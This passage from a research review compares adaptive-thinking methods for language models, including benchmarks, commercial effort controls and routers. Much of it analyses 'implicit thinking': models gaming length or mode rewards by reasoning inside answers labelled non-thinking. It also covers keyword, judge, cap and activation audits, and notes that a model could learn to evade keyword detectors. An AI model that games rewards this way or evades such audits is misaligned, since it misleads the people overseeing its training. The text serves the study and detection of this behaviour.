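- A restart begins with a complete non-thinking answer. If the answer contains phrases such as "wait" or "let me check", or if the model was uncertain about enough of its tokens, the program discards it and the model starts again in thinking mode. The token count includes both attempts.

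The table gives accuracy and average tokens per response for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters.

| Test | Always thinking | Never thinking | Prompt | Router | Restart on phrases | Restart on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 85.0%, 9.1k | 86.8%, 1.7k | 85.4%, 6.5k | 85.8%, 6.2k | 86.2%, 7.8k | 84.8%, 11.1k |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0%, 23.1k | 53.3%, 12.8k | 80.0%, 20.2k | 73.3%, 22.4k | 60.0%, 32.2k | 63.3%, 32.7k |
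| GPQA | 54.5%, 15.9k | 53.0%, 3.1k | 63.1%, 12.2k | 52.0%, 11.1k | 52.5%, 15.0k | 55.6%, 18.4k |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.6%, 16.1k | 35.9%, 5.0k | 29.9%, 11.7k | 29.9%, 15.1k | 37.1%, 17.2k | 43.1%, 20.8k |
| Codeforces | 23.5%, 17.6k | 32.8%, 4.8k | 29.5%, 11.2k | 29.2%, 16.8k | 35.8%, 18.6k | 32.2%, 23.0k |
| Average | 50.9%, 16.4k | 52.4%, 5.5k | 57.6%, 12.4k | 54.0%, 14.3k | 54.3%, 18.2k | 55.8%, 21.2k |

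The average accuracies here are the means of the five scores in each column. The paper's averages are ten points lower for every method (40.9% for constant thinking, for instance). This looks like an arithmetic error, and it doesn't affect the differences between methods.

*HRBench* concludes that prompting offers the best trade-off because it is more accurate than constant thinking and uses 24% fewer tokens. The router and never thinking also beat constant thinking on both measures, although the paper says only prompting did. Never thinking scored 1.5 points higher than constant thinking with a third of the tokens. Prompting scored 5.2 points higher than never thinking but used 2.3 times as many tokens, a gain of about 0.08 points per hundred extra tokens. By comparison, thinking gained 0.35 points per hundred on AIME 2024 in the figures from Zhang and colleagues. Prompting is therefore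 a better choice than never thinking only for someone who gives little weight to token use.

Small differences in these scores are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Prompting's ten-point lead over constant thinking on AIME is three problems, and the restart results suggest that a score can change by two problems without any real difference in method. The uncertainty rule restarted all 30 AIME problems in thinking mode, using the same prompt format as constant thinking and the same greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. The scores should have matched, but restarting produced 19 correct answers and constant thinking produced 21.

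### Answers that may have been cut off

Never thinking scored higher overall than always thinking because of the programming tests, where it scored 14.3 and 9.3 points higher. It scored 16.7 points lower on AIME.

The much lower programming scores with thinking are more likely due to the output limit, which was 32,768 tokens for every method, than to thinking itself. A response that reaches the limit while the model is still thinking contains no answer and counts as wrong. The paper doesn't report how many responses were cut off, but the average lengths suggest it could have been as many as half of the thinking responses on the two programming tests. Greedy decoding may have increased the number, because it can make a model repeat the same text over and over.

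The developers also tested S1, which here limits thinking to 16,384 tokens and so leaves room for an answer. S1 scored 43.7% on LiveCodeBench and 35.2% on Codeforces, against 21.6% and 23.5% for unlimited thinking, although its responses were slightly longer on average. It averaged 57.6% across all five tests, the same as prompting. Much of prompting's apparent gain in accuracy over constant thinking may therefore come from finishing more answers.

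Differences in the prompts also complicate the comparison. The prompting method began by telling the model that it was an expert problem solver, while the baselines had no special instructions. A prompt can have a large effect even when the mode stays the same. Sketch-of-Thought, a method that asks for terse notes in non-thinking mode, scored 69.7% on GPQA with 3,200 tokens, while plain non-thinking scored 53.0% with 3,100. Isolating the value of choosing a mode would require testing the same prompt with thinking fixed on and with thinking fixed off.

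### Six models and what "non-thinking" means in each

The next table covers all six models, from 2 billion parameters to 1.1 trillion. The second column shows the tokens used by constant thinking. Each later column shows the change in average accuracy relative to constant thinking, in points, followed by the tokens used. The restart column shows results for the uncertainty rule.

| Model | Always thinking | Never thinking | Prompt | Router | Restart |
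|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 26.6k | +6.9, 14.0k | +1.4, 29.2k | +2.2, 24.7k | +2.3, 35.3k |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.4k | +1.5, 5.5k | +6.7, 12.4k | +3.2, 14.3k | +4.9, 21.2k |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.7k | −11.9, 0.8k | −3.5, 4.0k | −7.2, 9.1k | +0.4, 20.4k |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 13.5k | −24.5, 0.9k | −5.2, 8.2k | −12.3, 7.4k | −7.6, 10.0k |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 3.2k | −3.7, 1.7k | +7.3, 3.3k | +1.5, 2.7k | +8.4, 4.2k |
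| Kimi-K2.5 (1.1T) | 8.9k | −1.6, 2.4k | +6.9, 7.4k | +3.9, 7.4k | +0.6, 10.3k |

Prompting both improved accuracy and reduced token use on only two of the six models, Qwen3.5-9B and Kimi-K2.5. It used more tokens than constant thinking on the smallest model, and it reduced accuracy on gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B. The paper also states that restarts use extra tokens at every model size, but on Seed-OSS-36B they reduced token use by a quarter.

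*HRBench* attributes these differences to model size, but only the two Qwen models belong to the same family, so size is mixed up with the other differences between developers' models. Their reasoning controls also differ. The Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models have an on-off switch, Seed-OSS takes a token budget, and gpt-oss has only low, medium and high effort, so its "never thinking" figure presumably comes from low effort.

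The loss in accuracy without thinking is more closely related to the length of the non-thinking answers than to model size. The two models that lost the most, gpt-oss-20B and Seed-OSS-36B, wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens per non-thinking answer. The other four wrote between 1,700 and 14,000 and lost at most 3.7 points. Evidence from six models is only suggestive, but we would expect this pattern if long non-thinking answers contain much of the reasoning that thinking mode would have supplied.

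Turning thinking off doesn't guarantee a short answer. On AIME 2025, Qwen3.5-9B's non-thinking answers averaged 12,800 tokens, more than its thinking responses averaged on MATH500. Answers that long could result from reward hacking or could simply be long worked solutions, and it's impossible to tell which from a token count.

### What training added

The developers of *HRBench* also trained Qwen3.5-9B, using mathematics problems only. They sampled several responses to each problem in each mode and used them in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate the shortest correct response or, for the router, to pick the cheapest mode that succeeded. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses, made the shortest correct response more likely relative to longer or wrong ones. In the third version, GRPO used the reward

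$$R=c\,\Big[1+0.5\,\max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac{T}{T_{\text{ref}}}\Big)\Big],$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $T$ is the number of tokens in the response and $T_{\text{ref}}$ is the number that full thinking takes. A correct answer at half the reference length earns 1.25. The reward doesn't depend on the mode token. If $T$ counts the whole response, as it appears to, the model gains nothing by leaving the thinking part empty and reasoning in the answer.

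| Method | No training | Fine-tuning | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 57.6%, 12.4k | 57.8%, 10.4k | 58.3%, 9.7k | 57.9%, 8.5k |
| Router | 54.0%, 14.3k | 54.5%, 9.9k | 54.8%, 8.0k | 54.6%, 5.0k |
| Restart on uncertainty | 55.8%, 21.2k | 54.7%, 16.0k | 55.2%, 14.9k | 54.9%, 14.1k |

Training mainly reduced token use. GRPO reduced it most in all three methods, by 65% for the router and about a third for the other two. The paper recommends DPO for accuracy, but DPO's lead over the other kinds of training is at most half a point, far too small to support a ranking. With restarts, all three kinds of training slightly lowered average accuracy.

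For the prompting method, some of the savings probably came from shorter chains of thought rather than better choices of mode. After GRPO, the model sometimes summarised a long argument instead of working through it, which led to errors on problems with four or more steps. The paper doesn't include a model trained with the same reward but fixed in one mode, so its results don't show how much of the savings came from each source. AdaptThink, which the developers reimplemented on the same model, averaged 55.0% with 21% fewer tokens than constant thinking. It still used more than twice as many tokens as never thinking.

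The router should give a cleaner measure, because GRPO updated only the router, not the answering model. But its result on AIME is hard to explain, because the trained router averaged 7,100 tokens, fewer than either constant non-thinking (12,800) or constant thinking (23,100). The router may have sent many problems to the third option, thinking within a small budget, though the paper doesn't report how often it did so. Even then, its accuracy of 73.3% is surprising, because it is higher than that of full thinking.

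Other figures also warrant caution. Each method's accuracy on AIME was exactly the same before training and after all three kinds of training, even though its token counts fell by up to two-thirds. The fine-tuned prompting version scored 63.4% on GPQA, which would be 125.5 correct answers out of 198. This may be an unreported average of several runs. The token savings are large enough to be broadly believable, but the accuracies can't be used to tell which kind of training is best.

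### How Claude models decide how much to think

Adaptive thinking is Anthropic's term for letting Claude choose when to think, and users of some models can no longer turn thinking off. According to Anthropic's developer page *Thinking*, Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 reject any request to disable thinking, while Haiku 5.5 accepts such a request only at high effort or below. Models that reject the request can still skip thinking on simple questions.

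The effort level has five steps from "low" to "max". According to Anthropic's *Effort*, it affects everything the model writes, including tool calls, which the model makes less often at lower levels. Most models default to high effort, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. A customer who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting a level therefore goes from high effort to medium.

Anthropic warns that the same levels produce different amounts of thinking on Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5, and advises customers to test them again on their own tasks. Anthropic has also changed its description of the levels. The July 2026 version of its page on steering thinking stated that Claude always thinks at "max" and "xhigh". By October, Anthropic had replaced this with a statement that no level guarantees thinking on every request. Requests that only process the result of a tool call can skip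 thinking even at "max", and thinking per request tends to decrease as a conversation gets longer.

A customer can also add a sentence asking the model to think hard or to answer directly, though this works less reliably. Anthropic notes that the exact wording can matter. On Haiku 5.5, asking for a direct answer doesn't reliably reduce thinking.

*Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) gives the clearest public account of how the models learned this. Hallie, who works on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, explains that the tool sends the effort level to the model with the prompt, and that the model learned in training how to behave at each level. The level sets how thorough and certain the model must be before it treats a task as finished. Hallie adds that the team watches for overthinking during training because it makes the model less effective.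 The post doesn't describe a reward or explain how the team recognises overthinking.

Each response from a Claude model comes with a count of its thinking tokens, but Anthropic returns at most a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model. Some models may also refuse requests to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. Outside researchers can check how often a model skips thinking and look for signs of reasoning in the visible answer, but they can't compare that answer with the full chain of thought.

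### OpenAI's router and what replaced it

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between two models, one fast and one trained to reason at length. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router's choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals from real use: when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

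By listing these signals, OpenAI disclosed more than most developers do, but it did not say how it combined them or whether the router was penalized for using the slower model. The signals from users can also mislead the router, because people can see that an answer is slow or badly written but may not notice that a quick, fluent one is wrong. If they don't notice, they won't switch models, and the router will learn to treat the fast model as good enough.

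The router failed on launch day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it had been out of service for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). He promised to adjust the router's decision boundary, show users which model was answering, and make it easier to turn on thinking manually. Fortune (2025) reported that many critics blamed the router for the disappointing launch. OpenAI published no measurements, so it isn't clear how much of the dissatisfaction came from the outage, from the router's ordinary choices, and from the models themselves.

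Over the following year OpenAI gradually gave the choice back to users. On December 11, 2025 it ended automatic switching to the reasoning model for people on its free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. In March 2026 it moved automatic switching for paying users into a settings menu, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. For a time, users could not always tell when the Instant setting had passed a request to the reasoning model, because ChatGPT might not show any sign of it if the reasoning was brief, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*.

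OpenAI had said in the system card that it planned to combine the fast model and the reasoning model. It did this for ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers in August 2026, when a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, began to provide both instant answers and deeper reasoning. OpenAI also introduced a slider that lets these subscribers choose how much the model thinks, and a "Think" button for free users (*Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026).

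GPT-6 keeps the slider. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that a single model, GPT-6 Sol, covers the settings from Instant to Extra High, while the Pro setting uses the larger GPT-6 Astra. Business customers can let ChatGPT automatically think more while Instant is selected, but Plus and Pro users don't have this option on the website. ChatGPT may also now begin a response, continue thinking and then add more detail. Developers using OpenAI's API set an effort level instead, and OpenAI's developer guide, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists medium as the default for GPT-6.1 Sol.

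The change from a router to a single model could make a form of reward hacking possible. A single model that gives both instant and slow answers could learn to move its reasoning into the answer if its training rewarded brevity only in the thinking part. A router that only assigns questions, as in ThinkSwitcher, can't learn to do this.

### A lower default and the complaints that followed

The best-documented case of users objecting to less thinking involves Claude Code. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026 with high effort as the default. For some users, the model then occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium.

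Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks in internal tests. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on the default. On April 7 Anthropic reversed the change, which it now calls "the wrong tradeoff". Fortune (2026) reported in April that customers on the Pro versions of Cowork, a related product, and of the Claude desktop program could not change their default.

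Two other changes make it harder to measure how much harm the lower default did. From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some long sessions, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. From April 16 to 20, an instruction to keep answers short lowered the score on one of Anthropic's tests by 3%. Only the lower default was in effect for the first three weeks after March 4, so complaints from those weeks are better evidence about effort than later ones. But Anthropic found those early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

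An average score can also hide the harm from thinking less, since a small average loss may consist of no loss on most tasks and a serious loss on a few difficult ones, which users notice. Anthropic didn't publish the scores that led it to choose medium, so nobody outside the company can check whether this happened. The episode also isn't evidence that the model chose badly when to think. Anthropic changed the default setting but not the model, so even a model that allocated its effort perfectly could have done worse on hard tasks.

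### The missing reward

The reward for the research models in earlier sections is a formula that anyone can examine for loopholes. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published an equivalent for its commercial models. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a news article about the launch, says OpenAI did not disclose several details, including the router's architecture and the training methods. The public descriptions don't show whether either company used a non-thinking bonus, a penalty per token or examples of suitable behaviour at each effort level. They also don't show whether any length penalty covered the visible answer as well as the thinking.

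Without this information, an outsider can't conclude from a commercial model's long non-thinking answer that the model is exploiting its reward. Training may have rewarded correct answers in non-thinking mode without rewarding brevity, which made answers longer in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. Or the developers may have wanted full worked solutions. Short answers also don't prove that the reward had no loophole, because the developers could have found the exploit during training and fixed it. The lack of reported mode collapse is equally uninformative, since a company has no reason to release a model that collapsed.

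If a model made up for less thinking by reasoning in its reply, its replies should get longer at lower effort levels. Anthropic says that effort barely changes the length of Fable 5.2's replies, which is weak evidence against a large shift of reasoning into the reply. But the company gives no figures, and an average over all requests could hide a shift on the hardest ones.

Anyone can run Qwen3.5-9B and read its long non-thinking answers to AIME problems in full, but the published weights don't show which reward, if any, encouraged those answers.

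## Text audits: reasoning inside answers labelled non-thinking

If a model is more accurate when it reasons, and its training gives extra reward for non-thinking answers, it can get the most reward by labelling an answer as non-thinking and reasoning in it anyway. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this implicit thinking in released models, reproduced it in its own training run, and largely prevented it with a length cap. The evidence comes from text audits of how long non-thinking answers are and how often they contain words such as "wait".

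### When implicit thinking pays

Gan and colleagues start from AutoThink's basic reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one with thinking, and 2 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one without it. The average reward is therefore $p_t$ with thinking and $3p_n-1$ for a short direct answer, where $p_t$ and $p_n$ are the model's accuracies with thinking and with a short direct answer. If implicit thinking is as accurate as ordinary thinking, its average reward is $3p_t-1$.

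Implicit thinking earns more reward than a short answer whenever reasoning helps. It earns more than ordinary thinking when $3p_t-1>p_t$, that is, when $p_t>1/2$.

| Accuracy with thinking | Accuracy of a short answer | Reward for thinking | Reward for a short answer | Reward for implicit thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.20 |

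The penalty for wrong non-thinking answers therefore discourages implicit thinking on the hardest questions. AutoThink's first training stage weakens this effect when thinking is the more common mode. If 75% of responses involve thinking, the rewards for correct and wrong thinking responses fall to 0.5 and −0.5, so implicit thinking has a higher expected reward than explicit thinking at any accuracy above 25%. The 1.5B model averaged 27.5% on AIME 2024 before training, just above that threshold.

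AdaptThink also gives its bonus to wrong answers, so implicit thinking gets a higher reward than ordinary thinking at every level of accuracy. The gain is 0.05, which is small compared with the 0.60 in the first row of the table.

### A cap based on the model's own solutions

In one of Gan and colleagues' examples, an AutoThink model answers a problem about a woman who walks nine kilometres and stops at a coffee shop. The response begins with the marker that closes the thinking part, so it counts as non-thinking. It then reasons at length, with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and writes the closing marker again before giving the correct answer, 204. The second marker is a particularly clear sign of reasoning in the answer, since the thinking part had already ended.

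Thinking-Based Non-Thinking (TNT) caps the length of non-thinking answers separately for each question. After a chain of thought, a reasoning model normally writes out a clean solution, and a non-thinking answer that contains no hidden reasoning should be about as long as that solution. TNT averages the length of the solution part over the thinking responses in the rollout group and sets the cap at twice that average. If the group has no thinking responses, the cap is 1,000 tokens.

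| Response | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Non-thinking, within the cap | 2 | −1 |
| Non-thinking, over the cap | −2 | −2 |

On one easy problem, for example, the untrained model used 1,342 tokens for thinking and then wrote a 479-token solution. If that solution were typical of its group, the cap would be 958 tokens. The trained model answered the same problem directly in 579 tokens. A hidden chain of thought as long as the original would have exceeded the cap.

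A model could in principle loosen the cap by padding the solutions in its thinking responses, but training does not encourage this. Padding one response can only raise the rewards of the others in its group, which lowers the padded response's advantage.

Gan and colleagues trained with GRPO, without a supervised stage, on the 40,000 mathematics problems that AdaptThink and AutoThink also used. They used AutoThink's ellipsis prompt to get both thinking and non-thinking responses. Responses could be up to 16K tokens long in training and 32K in testing. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests.

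| Starting model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.0% | 41.0% | 12,736 | 5,893 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.0% | 43.5% | 6,612 | 3,908 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.0% | 54.2% | 9,833 | 4,760 |

The first row shows a token saving of 54%. The paper's text gives the saving as 46.2%, which is roughly the share of tokens that remained. AutoThink's final model, from the same starting point, scored 40.0% with 6,352 tokens, so TNT's lead is small. On GPQA, which is outside the training data, TNT halved the 1.5B model's token use and lost one point of accuracy, or about two questions.

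Little of this saving can come from skipping thinking on hard questions, because the 1.5B model seldom skipped it on them. It chose non-thinking mode for only 1.7% of responses on AIME 2024, compared with 29.4% on AMC23, a set of easier competition problems. But its thinking responses on AIME 2024 shrank from 16,865 tokens to 8,633. A response that hit the 16K training limit before reaching an answer earned nothing, which favours shorter chains of thought even though the reward has no length term for thinking responses.

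### What happened without the cap

An ablation gives the most direct evidence that the cap matters. Gan and colleagues retrained the 1.5B model with AutoThink's basic reward and no cap, then searched its non-thinking answers for words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Double-Check". The table shows the share of answers that contained at least one of these words, averaged over three tests.

| Training | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 500 |
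|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 3.9% | 17.9% | 94.2% |
| TNT | 0% | 7.2% | 5.1% |

Non-thinking answers to the training questions also became much longer in the run without the cap, and the model's total token use on AIME 2024 did not fall.

Answer length alone can't explain a difference this large, so the model must have started using the keywords more often per token without the cap. Longer answers have more chances to contain a keyword, but if the rate per token were the same in both runs, the answers without the cap would have to be about 54 times as long. TNT's final model averaged about 800 tokens per non-thinking answer on these tests, and 54 times that is more than 40,000 tokens, which is over the test limit.

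The same reward doesn't always have this effect. When Tu and colleagues tried it on the same starting model, training collapsed into thinking mode. Their first stage limited responses to 8K tokens instead of 16K, which left less room for implicit thinking. Chance may also have played a part. Gan and colleagues report no repeat runs, so how often the exploit appears is unknown.

### How long the non-thinking answers are

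Gan and colleagues also tested the released 1.5B models from earlier papers. The average column covers all five tests for every model except Thinkless, whose average leaves out the two AIME sets because it never used non-thinking mode on them.

| Model | Non-thinking tokens, AIME 2024 | Thinking tokens, AIME 2024 | Non-thinking tokens, average | Non-thinking share, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
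| AutoThink, first stage | 10,845 | 11,976 | 5,876 | 22.8% |
| AutoThink, final | 4,537 | 10,655 | 2,570 | 13.3% |
| AdaptThink, no bonus | 5,468 | 10,536 | 3,246 | 11.3% |
| AdaptThink, bonus 0.02 | 6,549 | 11,050 | 4,103 | 42.9% |
| AdaptThink, bonus 0.05 | 4,076 | 11,137 | 2,281 | 44.2% |
| Thinkless | n/a | 11,439 | 402 | 0% |
| TNT | 995 | 8,633 | 837 | 1.7% |

After AutoThink's first stage, non-thinking answers on AIME 2024 were 91% as long as thinking ones, so the label was almost no guide to length. Before this training, the same model averaged 5,793 tokens on the same benchmark when Tu and colleagues used a prompt that suppressed thinking. The first stage made non-thinking answers nearly twice that long, whereas AdaptThink with its standard bonus produced shorter ones than the untrained model.

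These comparisons are imperfect because each trained model chooses which questions to answer without thinking, and tends to choose easier ones. Tu and colleagues avoided this problem by forcing AutoThink's final model to answer every question in non-thinking mode. It averaged 8,668 tokens on AIME 2024, compared with 4,537 in Gan and colleagues' test on the questions where it chose that mode itself. Its accuracy in the forced test was 32.7%, up from 15.8% for the untrained model with thinking suppressed.

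When the final model chose its own mode on AIME 2024, it averaged 9,514 tokens and scored 34.6%. Preventing it from thinking cut its tokens by only 9%, so much of the reasoning that once went into the thinking part had evidently moved into the answer. Tu and colleagues' own keyword count on MATH500 looked more reassuring. Training reduced self-talk words such as "wait", especially in non-thinking answers. Words for checking and calculating were slightly more common in non-thinking answers than in thinking responses.

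Thinkless had the shortest non-thinking answers and the fewest keywords. Gan and colleagues attribute this to its supervised stage, which used about two million examples, roughly 50 times the number of problems in its reinforcement learning stage. Thinkless also gives a higher reward for correct non-thinking answers, so it has the same kind of incentive to reason inside them. But if fine-tuning has made long reasoning after the non-thinking token very rare, reinforcement learning has almost no examples of it to reinforce. Selection also improves Thinkless's results here, because it used non-thinking mode for at most 5% of the responses on any of these tests.

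### Why AdaptThink's own audit looks better

In the AdaptThink paper, Zhang and colleagues checked whether training had caused implicit thinking. For the test questions on which AdaptThink chose non-thinking mode, they searched three sets of text for words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

| Text searched | 1.5B, with keywords | 1.5B, tokens | 7B, with keywords | 7B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
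| Solution part of the original model's thinking responses | 9.5% | 1,799 | 0.7% | 321 |
| Original model's non-thinking answers | 8.2% | 665 | 0.9% | 341 |
| AdaptThink's non-thinking answers | 7.9% | 826 | 4.2% | 426 |

The smaller model shows no increase in keywords. The share of the larger model's answers containing a keyword rose more than fourfold, though Zhang and colleagues call the increase slight. The audit covered roughly 1,700 of its answers, so about 15 contained a keyword before training and about 70 afterwards, too large a rise to be sampling noise. Both models' answers also became about a quarter longer.

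Gan and colleagues, by contrast, report that AdaptThink's non-thinking answers were much more likely than TNT's to contain keywords, and the lengths they measured were several times those in Zhang and colleagues' audit. The difference is probably due mainly to the choice of questions. Zhang and colleagues tested on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024. If every answer counted equally, at least two-thirds of the answers in the 1.5B audit were to GSM8K's school problems, which require little reasoning. Gan and colleagues left out GSM8K and MATH500 because they considered them too easy.

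The output limit also matters, since Zhang and colleagues stopped responses at 16K tokens and Gan and colleagues at 32K. A few answers that never finish can dominate the average length. If one answer in ten ran on to the limit, doubling the limit would add about 1,600 tokens to the mean. It would raise the share of answers with keywords much less, because an answer that has already run for 16K tokens has probably used one.

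Finally, the two keyword lists may differ. Gan and colleagues' includes "Double-Check", which a careful writer might use in an ordinary solution.

### What a keyword can and cannot detect

The first row of that table gives a rough false-alarm rate. It covers the tidy solutions that follow a chain of thought, and 9.5% of the 1.5B model's contained a keyword. Gan and colleagues report that TNT's rate of reward hacking stays below 10% on every test, but by this measure a rate just under 10% would be indistinguishable from the rate in ordinary solutions.

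The claim also rests on very few answers for the AIME tests. If Gan and colleagues sampled each problem 16 times, as Tu and colleagues did, TNT gave about eight non-thinking answers on AIME 2024. Even if none of the eight contained a keyword, the true share of non-thinking answers with one could be as high as 31%. Gan and colleagues excluded both AIME sets from the ablation because they had so few non-thinking answers.

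Keyword counts can also miss reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured an open hybrid model, Qwen3-4B, on AIME 2024. Its non-thinking answers averaged 12,506 tokens but only 0.17 reflection words, while its thinking responses averaged 16,466 tokens and 98 reflection words. The long non-thinking answers might be plain calculation, repetition or reasoning in a different style, and a keyword count doesn't show which.

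*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, instead used a language model, gpt-oss-20B, as a judge. The judge classified responses from three Qwen3 models as containing no reasoning, implicit reasoning or explicit reasoning. It found implicit reasoning in 92% to 100% of non-thinking answers. On MATH500, the figure for Qwen3-8B was 92%. But the model used only 113 reflection words across all 500 problems, so at most 23% of its answers can have contained one.

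The judge counted any chain-of-thought reasoning in the visible answer, so an ordinary worked solution would qualify, and the example prompt in the paper includes the instruction to "reason step by step". Wang and colleagues take the judge's verdicts as confirmation that reflection words indicate real reasoning, but this much broader definition is a simpler explanation for the verdicts. The judge's figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on implicit thinking than to an estimate of it.

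Zhu and colleagues use a measure that needs neither a word list nor a judge's definition. They ask how much more likely the original model would be to write a given response $y$ after a thinking prompt $p_T$ than after a non-thinking prompt $p_N$, averaged over its tokens:

$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\,\log\frac{P(y\mid p_T)}{P(y\mid p_N)}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the original model gives to the whole response, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in it. They then pair non-thinking answers from the trained and untrained models and compare their scores. When they trained Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, the trained model's answer scored higher in 94% of pairs, where no change would give 50%. The score reflects style as well as reasoning, so it still doesn't show whether the extra text helped the model reach the answer. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, test this by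 intervening on activations.

Zhang and colleagues suggest eliminating implicit thinking by giving zero reward to responses that contain it. If a program detected those responses by keywords, the model could learn to reason without using the keywords, and the audit would stop working. A length cap is harder to evade, because long reasoning takes tokens whatever words the model uses.

### One cap for all questions, or one for each

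Gan and colleagues argue that a single cap for all questions cannot work well. Suppose a solution with no hidden reasoning takes 250 tokens on an easy question and 1,200 on a hard one. A single cap of 1,000 would leave 750 tokens for hidden reasoning on the easy question and reject the solution to the hard one. TNT's caps would be 500 and 2,400 tokens.

The TNT paper's argument is sensible, but its experiments don't test it. The paper attributes AdaptThink's implicit thinking to a uniform cap on non-thinking answers, but the AdaptThink paper describes only a 16K context for training, with no smaller limit for non-thinking mode. A direct test would train TNT with a fixed cap and change nothing else.

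TNT's caps also depend on the solution part being free of reasoning. In AdaptThink's audit, the 1.5B model's solution parts averaged 1,799 tokens on questions that it could answer directly in 665. A cap of twice that average would be about 3,600 tokens, enough to hide a good deal of reasoning. A few very long solutions may have inflated the average, but they would inflate TNT's caps too, because TNT also uses the mean.

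The cap can also penalise honest answers. A correct non-thinking answer one token over the limit earns −2, less than a wrong answer of any other kind. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in either mode, and a share $s$ of its honest non-thinking answers exceed the cap. Non-thinking earns $1.7-3.7s$ on average and thinking earns 0.9, so training favours thinking once $s$ exceeds about 22%, even though thinking doesn't improve accuracy. This may be one reason TNT so rarely skips thinking, along with the lower accuracy of short answers on hard problems.

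### Implicit thinking without a bonus

The AdaptThink models' non-thinking answers averaged 3,246 tokens with no non-thinking bonus and 2,281 with a bonus of 0.05, even though the model with the bonus used non-thinking mode on far more of the hard questions. Under the incentive argument, a larger bonus should produce more implicit thinking, so the answers should have been longer with the bonus. Each setting had only one run, so the difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the bonus caused the long answers.

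A reward for accuracy is enough to lengthen non-thinking answers. In Zhu and colleagues' training, which gave no bonus for the label, Qwen3-8B's non-thinking answers to AIME problems grew from 2,700 tokens to 7,200. Reflection words per answer rose from 1.3 to 13.0, counted with a broader word list than the other audits used. The model had no thinking mode available, so it could gain from reasoning only by doing it in the answer.

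Implicit thinking can appear even without reinforcement learning, when a model carries over habits from thinking examples in its fine-tuning data. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on direct answers alone, and its answers on MATH500 averaged 430 tokens with no reflection words. When they fine-tuned the same model on both thinking and direct examples, its non-thinking answers averaged 2,971 tokens and contained 64,622 reflection words in total. Accuracy in non-thinking mode was 77.4%, compared with 53.1% for the model trained only on direct answers.

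Some designers want this behaviour. *When to Continue Thinking*, by Zhang and colleagues, relies on the model to resume reasoning when a question is hard. The same behaviour would count as reward hacking under AutoThink, whose designers intended the higher reward for answers without a chain of thought.

Gan and colleagues' ablation shows that a cap can stop implicit thinking, but not what caused it. Both of their runs gave a reward of 2 for a correct non-thinking answer and 1 for a correct thinking answer. A third run, with equal rewards and no cap, would show how much of the rise to 94.2% came from the higher reward for non-thinking answers.

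## Interventions on activations: how much of a non-thinking gain is thinking

Training may make a model's non-thinking answers longer and more hesitant without those changes causing it to solve more problems. Liu and Honavar tested for a causal link by changing a model's internal state while it wrote non-thinking answers, then measuring its accuracy. They call a gain in non-thinking mode "thinking leakage" if it depends on reasoning the original model could already do in thinking mode. By their measure, leakage accounts for 42% to 79% of the gain in the nine trained models where the test applies.

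### Finding a direction for thinking

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and after each one the token's activations are a list of 4,096 numbers, which the next layer takes as input.

Liu and Honavar had the original model answer the same problems in both modes. They averaged the activations at layer 20 over the tokens written in each mode, then subtracted the non-thinking average $\bar h_N$ from the thinking average. The result, $v$, is an arrow from the model's typical non-thinking state to its typical thinking state. For any other average state $h$, the distance along this arrow is its engagement:

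$$e(h)=\frac{(h-\bar h_N)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

The original model's engagement is 0 in non-thinking mode and 1 in thinking mode.

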